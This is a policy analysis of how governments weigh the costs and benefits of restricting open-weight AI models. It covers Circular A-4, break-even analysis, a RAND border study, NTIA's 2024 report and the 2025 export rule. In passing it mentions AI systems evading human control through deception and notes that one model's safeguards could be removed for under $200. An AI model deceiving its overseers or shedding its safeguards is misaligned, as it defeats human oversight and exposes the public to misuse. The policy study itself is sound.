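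The two versions also differ on harm abroad. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, contrast the domestic focus of the 2003 version with the draft, which allowed agencies to count effects on foreigners living abroad. The final text kept this for some cases and also let agencies count effects on American strategic interests. An agency that took a global view still had to report effects on US citizens and residents separately if it reasonably could. Under the final text, an analyst could have included harm to a downloadable model's foreign victims in the main estimate, whereas the 2003 text keeps it in a separate one.

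Under smaller changes, agencies had to put a summary table of important unquantified effects where policymakers and the public would see it. They were also encouraged to explain why if they assumed full compliance when it was unlikely. That assumption would have been hard to justify for a rule on model weights, because anyone with a copy of the files can break the rule from a laptop.

### The return to the 2003 text

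Accounts date the end of the 2023 Circular to either January or February 2025 because it took two documents. On January 31, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed the head of OMB to revoke the 2023 Circular and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so in memo M-25-15, which the White House list of OMB memoranda dates to February 12. February is the better date because the order did not itself revoke the Circular. The White House list runs to late June 2026 and has no later memo on Circular A-4.

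The 2023 version had little time to influence rulemaking. It applied to newly proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025, six weeks before OMB withdrew it. Two months later, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) likewise withdrew the newer version of a related circular and restored the 1992 guidance on federal spending programmes, with a standard discount rate of 7%. That guidance would matter if the government compared a restriction on weights with spending on defences, such as vaccine stockpiles, whose benefits may come decades later.

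Executive Order 14192 also requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for every new one, and savings from repeals must offset the new costs. This regulatory budget counts only costs, so a rule that prevented an epidemic would use as much of an agency's allowance as a useless rule that cost the same. The order exempts regulations that relate to national security, homeland security or foreign affairs. An export control on model weights could plausibly qualify, but a general safety rule for AI developers might not, so the legal basis an agency chooses could matter more than its estimate of the harm.

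### Brussels and London

The European Commission's toolbox also calls for sensitivity analysis when a result depends on uncertain assumptions, but it gives officials more room to leave effects unpriced. They can use multi-criteria analysis, which involves scoring each policy option against several objectives, weighting the objectives and comparing the totals. This lets them consider the protection of fundamental rights alongside compliance costs in euros. The valuation problem remains, because someone has to choose the weights and different weights can reverse the ranking.

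EU institutions can also appeal to the precautionary principle, which allows them to act against a possible serious harm before the science is settled. Since 2000, the Commission's policy has been that such measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to review as evidence comes in. An official could therefore defend a restriction without an expected-harm figure, but would still have to compare costs and benefits in some way. The EU treaties mention the principle only for the environment, and the courts have extended it to health, so it is less clear how far it applies to AI policy.

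In the UK, the 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book recommends "switching values", its name for break-even figures. A switching value is the level an uncertain input would have to reach for the recommended option to change. Departments normally count effects on UK society, while under the Commission's toolbox, officials should also consider effects on countries outside the EU, especially developing ones.

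The Green Book deals with catastrophe partly through its discount rate. The standard rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years, of which one percentage point allows for the chance that a disaster or upheaval wipes out a policy's future benefits. This allowance makes sense for a bridge, but an analyst who applied it to a policy against catastrophes would discount the policy's benefits because of the same risk the policy is meant to reduce. For risks to life and health, the Green Book starts from a lower rate of 1.5%, which still includes the allowance.

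The table gives the present value of a $1 trillion loss under each set of rules.

| Guidance | Discount rate | Loss in 5 years | Loss in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 (in force), lower rate | 3% | $863 billion | $228 billion |
| US, 2003 (in force), higher rate | 7% | $713 billion | $34 billion |
| US, 2023 (revoked) | 2% | $906 billion | $372 billion |
| EU toolbox | 3% | $863 billion | $228 billion |
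| UK Green Book, standard rate | 3.5%, then 3% after 30 years | $842 billion | $197 billion |

For a loss five years away, the highest discount rate gives a value about a fifth lower than the lowest rate does. For a loss 50 years away, it gives one-eleventh of the value. The choice of rate therefore matters little for fraud and cyberattacks over the next few years. It matters far more to anyone mainly concerned about a catastrophe that would reduce the number or welfare of people living much later.

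### How break-even analysis works

All three governments' manuals leave an analyst with the same difficulty when the main benefit of a rule has no reliable number. Break-even analysis starts from the figures the analyst does have, usually the costs, and works backwards to what the missing figure would have to be. For a restriction on open weights, the calculation is:

**break-even effectiveness = (benefits of openness lost + cost of compliance) ÷ expected harm**

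The earlier example used invented figures of $100 million in lost benefits, $10 million in compliance costs and $280 million in expected harm a year. With those figures, the restriction would have to remove 39% of the harm to break even. If the catastrophe in that example were ten times less likely, the restriction would have to remove 58%.

This version requires an estimate of expected harm. An analyst who doesn't have one can pick one kind of incident and divide the annual cost of the rule by the loss from a single incident, which gives the number of incidents the rule would have to prevent each year to break even. A rule that costs $50 million a year breaks even against a $500 million attack if it prevents one every ten years. This second version is easier to do but also much easier to misread, as the following case shows.

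### RAND's study of the land border

Until the late 2000s, Americans could drive back from Canada or Mexico without a passport. A 2004 law required a plan for checking the identity and citizenship of people entering the country, and the Department of Homeland Security proposed that they carry a passport, a new passport card or a "trusted traveler" card. The department could estimate the rule's cost but had no good way to estimate how many attacks it would stop. In a RAND Corporation paper, *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) calculated how effective the rule would need to be to justify its cost.

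They took the cost from Industrial Economics, the consulting firm that was preparing the department's analysis and paid for their study. It included the price of the documents, the value of trips that people would no longer make and the equipment at border posts. The department's preferred version, which exempted children under 16, would cost $360 million a year. Other versions and assumptions about future travel put the cost between $260 million and $520 million.

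The estimates of terrorism losses came from a model that Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. The model combined dozens of attack types with several thousand possible targets. Physical simulations estimated the damage from each combination, and experts who met twice a year judged how likely it was. Multiplying probability by damage and adding up the results gave an annual average of 450 deaths, 8,350 injuries and about $1.3 billion in property damage and business interruption.

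LaTourrette and Willis then tried several methods of putting a dollar value on the casualties. The one with the lowest value per death, about $1.1 million, counted only medical bills and lost productivity. They treated this as a lower bound because it leaves out pain and most of what people would pay to stay alive. A second method used a VSL of $3 million or $6 million, the values they attributed to the Department of Transportation and EPA at the time, and $79,000 for every injury that was more than minor, regardless of severity. A third kept the same VSLs but valued injuries by the quality of life that victims of car crashes had lost. Oddly, it valued "severe" injuries below the less grave "serious" ones, because more of the severe injuries in the underlying data had healed completely.

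With a VSL of $3 million and the flat value for injuries, losses came to roughly $2.7 billion a year, including $1.35 billion for deaths, about $0.1 billion for injuries and $1.3 billion for property. The border rule's cost of $360 million is 13% of that total, so the rule would have to remove 13% of the country's terrorism risk to be worth its cost. The table shows how this percentage changes with the pricing method, and when the risk is half or twice the model's standard estimate.

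| How the study priced casualties | Annual loss at standard risk | Cut needed at half the risk | Cut needed at standard risk | Cut needed at twice the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and productivity costs only | $2.1 billion | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
| $3 million VSL, flat value for injuries | $2.7 billion | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
| $3 million VSL, quality of life | $3.2 billion | 22% | 11% | 5.6% |
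| $6 million VSL, flat value for injuries | $4.1 billion | 18% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| $6 million VSL, quality of life | $5.2 billion | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

LaTourrette and Willis emphasised a range of 7% to 13%, which leaves out the lower-bound pricing method and assumes that the standard risk estimate is right. The required cut ranges from 3.5% to 35% across all cases. Uncertainty about the level of risk accounts for a factor of four in that wider range, and the price put on casualties accounts for a factor of two and a half.

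The standard estimate may be too low or too high. It leaves out government buildings and employees, victims who were not at work, psychological injuries and indirect damage to the economy, because ordinary commercial policies didn't cover them. Including these would raise the losses and make the rule easier to justify. But the estimate's 450 deaths a year would equal an attack on the scale of September 11 every six or seven years, which now looks high. The company that sold the model also sponsored the RAND centre that carried out the study. This is a reason to want a second model, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong. LaTourrette and Willis themselves said that a comparison with other approaches would be constructive.

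A required cut of 13% was also harder to achieve than it sounds, because it applied to all the terrorism risk in the model, including attacks by people who were born in the United States or arrived by air. If people who came in by land accounted for, hypothetically, a fifth of the risk, the rule would have to prevent about two-thirds of the damage they would otherwise have done. Judging whether 13% was plausible requires knowing the actual share, which the study doesn't give.

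The rule took effect in June 2009. Congress had already called for tighter document checks, so the break-even figures could help officials choose between versions of the rule but were unlikely to stop it.

### Assumptions inside the calculation

LaTourrette and Willis also tried the simpler version for a nuclear explosion. The model contained 740 nuclear scenarios with an average loss of $42 billion. They put the cost of the rule at $425 million a year rather than $360 million, and found that it would break even if it prevented one explosion a century. In the worst scenario, with a loss of $625 billion, preventing one explosion every 1,400 years would be enough. The border and the documents are the same in both calculations, and the results differ only because the analyst chose a more damaging explosion.

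In *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (2009), Scott Farrow and Stuart Shapiro criticised the assumptions hidden in Homeland Security's break-even calculations. Some algebra shows where such assumptions come in. Suppose that without a rule the yearly chance of an attack is p₀ and the loss from it is L₀, and that with the rule they are p₁ and L₁. The benefit of the rule is then:

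**benefit = (p₀ × L₀) − (p₁ × L₁)**

The single-incident version divides the cost of the rule by one loss, L, and treats the answer as the required fall in probability, p₀ − p₁. That is correct only if L₀ and L₁ are equal, meaning the rule makes attacks rarer but doesn't change their size. Many security measures instead reduce the harm an attack does without making it much rarer. For example, a stockpile of antidotes does little to stop anyone from releasing a chemical agent, but it reduces the number of people who die if someone does.

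The calculation also leaves out p₀, the baseline probability. A rule can't reduce the probability of an attack by more than p₀. If the yearly chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000, even a perfect border rule can't prevent one attack a century. A reader who sees only "one every hundred years" may think the requirement is modest when it is impossible. The RAND version with total expected losses makes this mistake less likely, because it shows that a rule costing more than all the baseline losses would need to cut them by more than 100%.

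Another assumption is that attackers give up if their first plan is blocked. LaTourrette and Willis warned that terrorists may switch to a different weapon or a less protected target, in which case the rule has moved the risk without reducing it. Users of open models can switch even more easily. A fraudster who can't download one model can download another, or go back to the tools fraudsters used before. An analysis of a single model and a single kind of attack would count the prevented use as a gain and leave out the harm done with the substitute.

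Finally, the method usually takes the cost as fixed and solves for effectiveness, although stricter enforcement costs more and probably prevents more harm. A lightly enforced restriction on weights would have a low break-even figure because it would cost little, but the light enforcement would also make it less likely to reach that figure.

### What a break-even figure can settle

Break-even analysis can settle the easy cases. If a restriction would have to remove more than 100% of the expected harm, its priced costs exceed its priced benefits, and any case for it has to rest on effects the analyst hasn't priced. If it would have to remove only 0.01%, almost any reduction in harm would justify it, provided that the estimate of expected harm is sound. Most contested rules fall in between. For the border rule, officials had to decide whether travel documents could plausibly remove about a tenth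 of the terrorism risk, and the calculation didn't help them decide. LaTourrette and Willis were clear that their method cannot predict whether a regulation will achieve the reduction it needs to break even.

Break-even analysis can still help people identify what they disagree about. People who disagree about a restriction on weights may disagree about the probability of an attack, the number of deaths, the availability of other models or the value of openness. A break-even curve shows how effective a restriction must be to justify its cost at each level of expected harm, so people who use it have to state how large they think the harm is. If one side believes the harm is $10 billion a year and the other believes it is $100 million, they can stop arguing about compliance costs and focus on that difference.

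The curve is less informative when losses are fat-tailed, with rare extreme events making up much of the expected total. A few ordinary years of data are then a poor guide to the average, and adding or removing one extreme scenario can move the break-even point a long way. LaTourrette and Willis thought that a measure might be justified even if it failed the expected-value test, provided it limited the worst outcomes, because a country might never recover from them.

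An agency that wants to go further than break-even analysis has to estimate how effective a policy would be. LaTourrette and Willis listed three ways to do this: evaluating a programme after it has started, simulating it, and asking experts. Only evaluation produces direct evidence. For open weights, a government would have to restrict some releases and then find out which attacks had not happened, or allow them and try to trace later attacks back to the released weights. Simulations and expert opinion are available earlier, but for an unprecedented kind of attack they depend on much the same guesses that led the analyst to use break-even analysis.

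Both versions of Circular A-4 leave room for this judgement, telling analysts that they cannot do good regulatory analysis "according to a formula". *Guidance Is Not Enough*, an article on the 2023 revision, singles out that sentence and questions whether agencies have the people, data and money to exercise judgement well. An agency assessing open weights would need staff who understood epidemics, cybercrime and software distribution as well as economics, and they would have to reach a view before the next large release.

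## What did the 2024 US report on open weights weigh, and what did it leave without a price?

NTIA published the US government's main assessment of open-weight models in July 2024. The agency described the risks and benefits in words, decided that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, and recommended monitoring instead. The report contains no figure in money, deaths or probability for any kind of misuse harm, and it does not attempt a break-even analysis.

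### The mandate and the models it covered

Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order on AI, required both the report and a public consultation. NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. The findings rest largely on this feedback, much of which came from organisations with a stake in the outcome. Meta, which published its models' weights, and OpenAI, which kept its leading models' weights private, both sent comments, as did civil rights groups, trade associations and university researchers.

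The order covered "dual-use foundation models". These are models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform that well, even if its developer has added safeguards. The order's examples of dangerous tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

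NTIA treated 10 billion parameters as the cut-off, which excluded many models that people were already misusing. No open image generator was that large in mid-2024, and Evo, a model for designing DNA, had about 7 billion parameters. The agency knew that size was a poor guide to ability, and noted that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. It therefore discussed smaller models as a sign of what larger ones might do, but a restriction based on the order's definition would not have applied to the smaller models.

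The report gave little more than an endnote to the risk that AI systems might evade human control. The agency wrote there that it could not yet discuss the risk in depth because AI agents at the time could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own.

### Marginal risk in six steps

NTIA borrowed the idea of marginal risk from Kapoor and colleagues, whose framework adapts threat modelling, a method computer security teams use to work out who might attack a system and how. The analyst goes through six steps for each kind of misuse:

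1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
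6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples and got opposite results. The first was the use of models to find flaws in software. Attackers already had free tools for this in early 2024, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model. Defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the marginal risk to be low, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to such tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. An analyst would have to recheck these assumptions with each generation of models.

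The other example was sexual imagery of real people made without consent. Photo-editing software and earlier AI tools had long made this possible, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But open models allowed people with no particular skill to make convincing images of a specific person on an ordinary laptop or even a phone. The marginal risk was considerable and the defences were weak. It was no longer feasible to stop the general models from spreading, but authorities and websites could still act against the images and against models tailored to make them.

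The framework also helps explain why researchers disagreed so much. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The study on biological weapons, for example, had not established the existing risk or shown that open models added to it. It therefore can't support a claim about marginal risk by itself, though that doesn't make it wrong. Several of Kapoor's co-authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, and so had an interest in a demanding standard of proof. But commenters with very different views also told NTIA that marginal risk was the right thing to measure.

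Kapoor and colleagues state that the framework has no mechanism for trading marginal benefits against marginal risks, and that it leaves out both the opportunity cost of keeping a model closed and any risks nobody has thought of. Even an agency that used it perfectly would need some other way to compare benefits and risks before deciding whether to allow a release.

NTIA followed parts of the framework closely. For most harms it named the threat, compared open models with closed ones and with older technology, and looked for evidence of a difference. It was less systematic about defences. It mentioned phishing filters, controls on dangerous materials and moderation by websites, but did not estimate how much harm any of them would prevent.

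The two approaches also use different baselines. In the framework's second step, the baseline is the risk without open models, so all the harm from open image generators counts as added risk. When NTIA considers restricting weights, it includes that harm in the baseline because the generators are already in circulation.

### The evidence on each harm and benefit

The table lists the main subjects in each of the report's four substantive categories and any money figures given there. A fifth category, on uncertainty about the future, contains no estimates. In it, NTIA argued that openness tends to produce more new uses of a technology and so probably increases both its benefits and its risks.

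| Category | Harms, and what open weights add | Benefits of openness | Money figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Weapons: unclear. Cyberattacks: unclear, perhaps most for phishing | Cyber defence, safety research, outside audits | Under $200 to remove one model's safeguards |
| Geopolitics | Military use by rival states: unknown | Wider use of American models, closer ties with allies | None |
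| Society | Abusive sexual imagery: higher risk. Political fakes, disinformation and discrimination: mixed or unclear | Research in the public interest, tools for small firms and artists, tests for bias | None |
| Competition and research | A misleading appearance of competition: possible | Easier market entry, more research, less reliance on a few models | "Trillions" from open-source software, plus computing and training costs |

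NTIA wrote that no model available at the time, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons than they could already get from the internet. On this point it most often cited a RAND exercise on biological attacks. Kapoor and colleagues cite the same exercise as one of two that found models gave no significant advantage over internet access in getting the necessary information.

The evidence was thinner than that conclusion suggests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that none of the small studies so far had tested a model deliberately trained on material such as virology papers. It also knew of no published test of how much biological design tools like Evo would help someone make a weapon. These are the models most likely to give an attacker real help, so the lack of evidence came partly from a lack of testing. The center added that less than a month after Evo's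 release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Other people may therefore add dangerous abilities that a developer left out of an open model. Both comments appear only in the endnotes.

NTIA's cyber evidence included a security firm's finding about Llama 2, but the report is inconsistent about how strong that finding was. The main text says the model "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details, while an endnote says it already had. The agency also cited a British government assessment that AI's near-term help in finding and exploiting software flaws would mostly go to attackers who were already capable. It thought open weights might add most in the near term to phishing and other ways of tricking people. Phishing is one of the easier harms to price, but the report gives no loss figures.

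According to the geopolitical section, rival governments could use American models instead of paying to train their own, learn from the American designs, and run the models on military networks where no American company could see them. This would weaken US controls on advanced chips, which are meant to make such models hard to build. NTIA noted that some Chinese laboratories had already used the design of Meta's Llama models. OpenAI argued in its comment that it could disrupt state-backed hackers only because they were using its models through its own service. NTIA observed that the hackers in that case had used closed models even though open ones were available. It called the overall marginal risk unknown and did not estimate the cost of losing a military or economic lead.

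Abusive sexual imagery is the clearest exception to this uncertainty. NTIA concluded that open models increased the marginal risk of both child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults made without consent. It cited researchers who documented a sharp rise in such material, much of it from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator whose training data included images of child abuse. The agency worried that the volume would overwhelm police and website moderators. The nearest thing to a baseline count is in a newspaper headline cited in an endnote, according to which technology companies reported over 45 million photos and videos of child sexual abuse in one year. That year was 2018, before these models existed.

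This was the best-documented harm in the report, but it provided little support for a restriction. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the cut-off, and its weights were already on many computers. Both are sensible reasons for setting the harm aside, because a rule about future large models would not have removed existing copies of a small one. But setting it aside meant that the decision rested mainly on harms that nobody had yet observed or measured.

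The evidence on political fakes was mixed. The best-known American case, a 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden's voice, was made with a closed commercial tool. In India, campaigners used open models to make personalised videos, but according to some accounts after the election, the expected confusion did not occur. Several researchers argued that spreading disinformation is harder than making it, so cheaper production might not matter much. NTIA also described how users can remove safeguards against biased output, but thought more research was needed to tell whether open models made discrimination substantially worse.

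The agency was also cautious about the benefits. It thought open weights would help smaller companies build products, but would probably not help them much in competing to train the most advanced models, which takes enormous computing power. Researchers would gain from examining a model's internals, but they often also need its training data. The "trillions" in the table come from research on ordinary open-source software, and the report has no comparable estimate for model weights.

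Most of the other money figures concern the cost of AI itself. In one endnote, NTIA estimated that the 350,000 specialised chips Meta planned to own would cost $7 billion, assuming a price of $20,000 each. It compared this with the $2.6 billion over six years that a government task force had requested for public AI research computing. NTIA made this rough estimate when discussing competition, but made no similar estimate for any misuse harm.

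### How it differs from a cost-benefit analysis

The report has some parts of the kind of cost-benefit analysis Circular A-4 describes, including a baseline, a set of alternatives and a list of advantages and disadvantages for each. But it isn't one, because it doesn't estimate the size of any advantage or disadvantage, give ranges for the uncertain ones, or discount future effects. NTIA didn't have to do any of this in a report to the president.

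The agency expected quantification to remain difficult even with perfect forecasts of what models could do. That is a good reason not to publish a single estimate of net benefits, but a weaker reason to leave out a break-even figure, which needs much less information. For example, a hypothetical restriction that cost $1 billion a year in lost benefits and compliance would have to prevent about 76 deaths a year to break even, at the Department of Transportation's 2023 value of $13.2 million per statistical life. If the restriction removed a quarter of the risk, the expected toll without it would have to be about 300 deaths a year, which is equivalent to roughly a 1-in-11,000 annual chance of an epidemic that killed 1% of Americans. Readers could then have argued about whether the real chance was higher or lower.

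NTIA did mention methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, including scenarios and plans that change as conditions do. It also warned, under two of its three policy options, that misuse might force the government to spend more on things like cyber defence, but it did not say how much more.

### A baseline that rises with every release

Judging each new model only against those already in circulation can lead to bad decisions. In an invented example, each new open model adds $50 million a year in expected harm and $30 million a year in benefits, and a system for blocking dangerous releases costs $30 million a year to run, however many it blocks. Blocking one model would prevent $50 million of harm but cost $60 million, half in lost benefits and half to run the system, so a regulator who considers only that model allows it. The next regulator does the same calculation and allows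 the next model. After ten releases, the models cause $500 million of harm a year. Blocking all ten would have cost $330 million a year, for a net gain of $170 million, but regulators who considered one model at a time would not have seen this.

A rising baseline also makes the evidence harder to find. An experiment with a few dozen volunteers might detect that a model doubled their chance of completing a dangerous task, but would almost certainly miss a 7% increase. Ten successive increases of that size would nearly double the chance, yet officials who require clear evidence of added risk before they act might never find it at any one step.

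In defence of NTIA, blocking the tenth model in the example would leave the other nine in circulation, so the full $500 million should not count in favour of blocking it. The agency also measured benefits against the same baseline, so each new model is credited only with the benefits it adds. The case-by-case method gives the wrong answer in the example because of the fixed $30 million. Without it, blocking even one model would be worthwhile, and the regulator would get the right answer every time.

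The report doesn't require a case-by-case approach either. NTIA wrote about deciding whether to restrict a "future set" of models, which could include every model developers release over the next ten years. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines as well as the status quo. Either approach would show the accumulated harm.

Using closed models for comparison, as NTIA did, creates a related problem. If closed models become more dangerous and their safeguards remain easy to get around, the risk that openness adds can shrink while the total danger grows. A low marginal risk is therefore not evidence that a model is safe. NTIA responded, reasonably, that the government should manage the risks of both open and closed models.

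### Three options and a recommendation to wait

NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions could have meant a ban on publication, export controls (which a January 2025 rule applied to some closed models), licences, or a staged release that began with approved researchers. The agency thought restrictions might keep dangerous models away from criminals and rival states, but expected them to slow safety research, push investment abroad, and achieve little if other countries kept publishing similar models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech, so restrictions could have led to years of litigation.

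Promoting openness, through subsidies or government purchasing for example, would have placed the least burden on developers but left officials less able to understand new risks. Monitoring would require new staff across the government and might force companies to disclose sensitive information. The agency warned that monitoring done badly could use up public money without reducing the risk much. The report does not estimate what any of the options would cost.

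NTIA chose monitoring. It found the evidence insufficient to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate then or that they never would be. This finding does not settle whether open models were doing more good than harm in 2024, and elsewhere NTIA said directly that it could not tell. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024), issued with the report, had a more confident tone and presented the recommendations as support for making powerful models' key components widely available.

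NTIA wanted officials to consider intervening in the future if marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. That is a tougher test than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which favors any restriction with a net benefit above zero. It may be sensible to require a margin of safety before limiting what people can publish, but without units for the risks or the benefits, nobody can check whether the test has been met.

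NTIA also argued that banning releases would cut off evidence the government needed, since outside researchers learn a great deal from models they can download. It acknowledged that officials might get proof of a serious risk only after a dangerous model was already public, so it proposed monitoring the best closed models. Open models tend to match them after a delay, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", so tests of closed models could give officials some warning.

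Commenters disagreed about the length of that delay. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes its own models, said the delay had fallen from about 28 months to between eight and ten. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. If the shorter estimates are right, an agency would have less than a year to notice a dangerous ability, decide what to do and put a rule into effect. The estimates were also for 2024, and Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the abilities of open-weight models are increasingly at the frontier.

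### The monitoring plan and what became of it

The plan was to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if necessary. The government would support research, encourage or require audits, and keep a list of specific risks. Each risk would have indicators, thresholds and possible responses, so that officials would know in advance what would make them act. NTIA admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

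An appendix shows how the thresholds might work for a weapon that an individual could make with a model's help. One indicator is how much training the person would need, and the other is how hard the materials are to get. A table lists the responses officials would consider in each case. In the table, "models" means restricting certain open weights and access to certain closed models, "materials" means controlling the ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means security checks on customers who adapt closed models using sensitive data.

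| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
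| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

NTIA offered this as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists. Even so, it addresses much of the rising-baseline problem, because the thresholds are fixed levels of skill and access that don't move when a new model comes out. If the materials are lightly regulated, officials do nothing while only someone with a doctorate could make the weapon, but consider restrictions once someone with a master's degree could, whether it took one release or ten to reach that point.

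The grid also lets officials act without putting a price on anything. It omits the number of people the weapon could kill, although specialists could keep a separate grid for each type of weapon. It also leaves out the benefits a restriction would sacrifice. The agency said that officials should consider those benefits when they set the thresholds, so they would still have to weigh lives against the value of openness then.

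President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than six months after the report came out. The report was only advice, so the revocation did not cancel any rule on open weights, but it removed some of what the report's plan relied on. The order had required developers of certain powerful models to share safety test results with the government, a requirement NTIA had cited as a significant step towards better evidence. It had also started a hiring drive for AI specialists, which NTIA wanted to continue. The AI Safety Institute, which was supposed to test leading closed models, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

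Officials would have used the plan's thresholds to decide when to act, but the thresholds seem never to have appeared. Although governments and experts had often called risk thresholds a priority, Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that those specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated". They recommend that developers set lower warning levels for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't add protections to a model after publishing it. Their framework is voluntary and leaves the release decision to the company that built the model.

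## What have governments decided about open weights since 2024?

Less than six months after NTIA recommended monitoring, another part of the Commerce Department introduced its first export controls on AI model weights, but left out weights that developers had published. The federal government has since dropped the controls on closed weights and begun to promote open models, while China has drafted export controls that may cover some of its own developers' releases.

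### The January 2025 export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI diffusion rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it dealt with chips, but companies would also need a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations, a threshold the bureau used as a rough measure of ability. The bureau would normally refuse a licence unless the destination was among 18 close partners, such as Japan and the UK. The rule also covered closed models that foreign developers had trained on chips made with American technology. Customers abroad could still use any model through an API.

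The bureau described the danger qualitatively. Citing the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security, it warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It called the potential risks from even one diversion of weights "extreme", because a terrorist group with a copy might permanently have the model's full abilities, and further copying would be hard to stop.

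The bureau exempted published weights, even though that reasoning seems to apply more strongly to publication, which gives everyone a copy at once. It did so partly because it doesn't generally require licences for published technology. It also knew of no open model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, and it considered the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Finally, it judged that the economic and social benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks".

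No figure supports either side of that judgement. The bureau gave examples of the benefits: small research groups can study safety and cyber defence, small companies can build products such as translation apps, and governments can examine a model's risks for themselves. It cited NTIA's report and promised to keep monitoring.

The examples are reasonable, but they come from smaller models. If no open model had passed 10²⁶ operations, a control that started there would not have affected any existing translation app. Covering open weights would instead have meant losing the benefits of larger models that nobody had yet published, and the bureau offered no evidence about those. It did say that the next generation of models, at 10²⁶ operations, would make dangerous activities significantly easier, yet the exemption had no upper limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration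 Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the press release issued with the rule, stated that models with widely available weights were not subject to controls.

The bureau also erred in weighing all the benefits of open models against all their risks, rather than weighing the harm a restriction would prevent against the benefits it would lose and the cost of running it. Suppose open models bring $500 million of benefits a year and cause $300 million of harm. The benefits outweigh the harm, but a licence requirement that stopped only the few most dangerous releases might still prevent $200 million of the harm while losing $50 million of benefits and costing $10 million to run, for a net gain of $140 million.

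### How the best open model set the limit for closed ones

The bureau also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. A closed model qualified if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best open model on a set of widely used benchmarks. Companies could classify their own models or rely on technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

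The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. This reasoning applies the idea of marginal risk to closed models.

As a result, the limit could rise as developers published better open models, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *The Parting Blow*. For example, three closed models trained with 2, 3 and 5 × 10²⁶ operations would all need a licence at first. If a developer then published an open model as capable as one that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, only the third closed model would still need a licence. The limit could not come down again, because nobody can withdraw an open model after it is published.

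Any developer in the world could have raised the limit, because the rule tied it to the most advanced published model, whoever published it. A Chinese laboratory could have freed an American company's closed models from export control by releasing a strong open one, and an American company could have done the same for its own older models. The bureau therefore made its power to restrict closed models depend on releases it could not control.

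The scheme's reliance on benchmarks was a weakness. A closed model could score slightly below the best open model on general tests and still be much better at a dangerous task, such as planning the synthesis of a toxin. The rule would have treated that model as harmless, even though thieves would have had good reason to want it. The limit also moved with each open release, which raised the level of danger treated as normal for closed models. Comparing models on dangerous skills would have been safer, but it would have required tests for each skill.

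### What the bureau counted

The bureau acknowledged that executive orders required it to assess costs and benefits, and that one of them emphasized quantifying both, but it estimated only the paperwork burden. It expected 800 additional submissions. If all were ordinary applications, which take 29.6 minutes each, exporters would spend about 395 hours on them. The rule contains no estimate of lost sales, benefits to foreign users or harm prevented.

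The law did not fully excuse the rule from economic analysis. Congress has exempted export controls of this kind from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. That exemption also meant the bureau didn't have to study the effect on small businesses, and it didn't do so. But Executive Order 12866 still applied, since it covers rules on exports of non-defence goods, and the rule was officially "significant" under that order.

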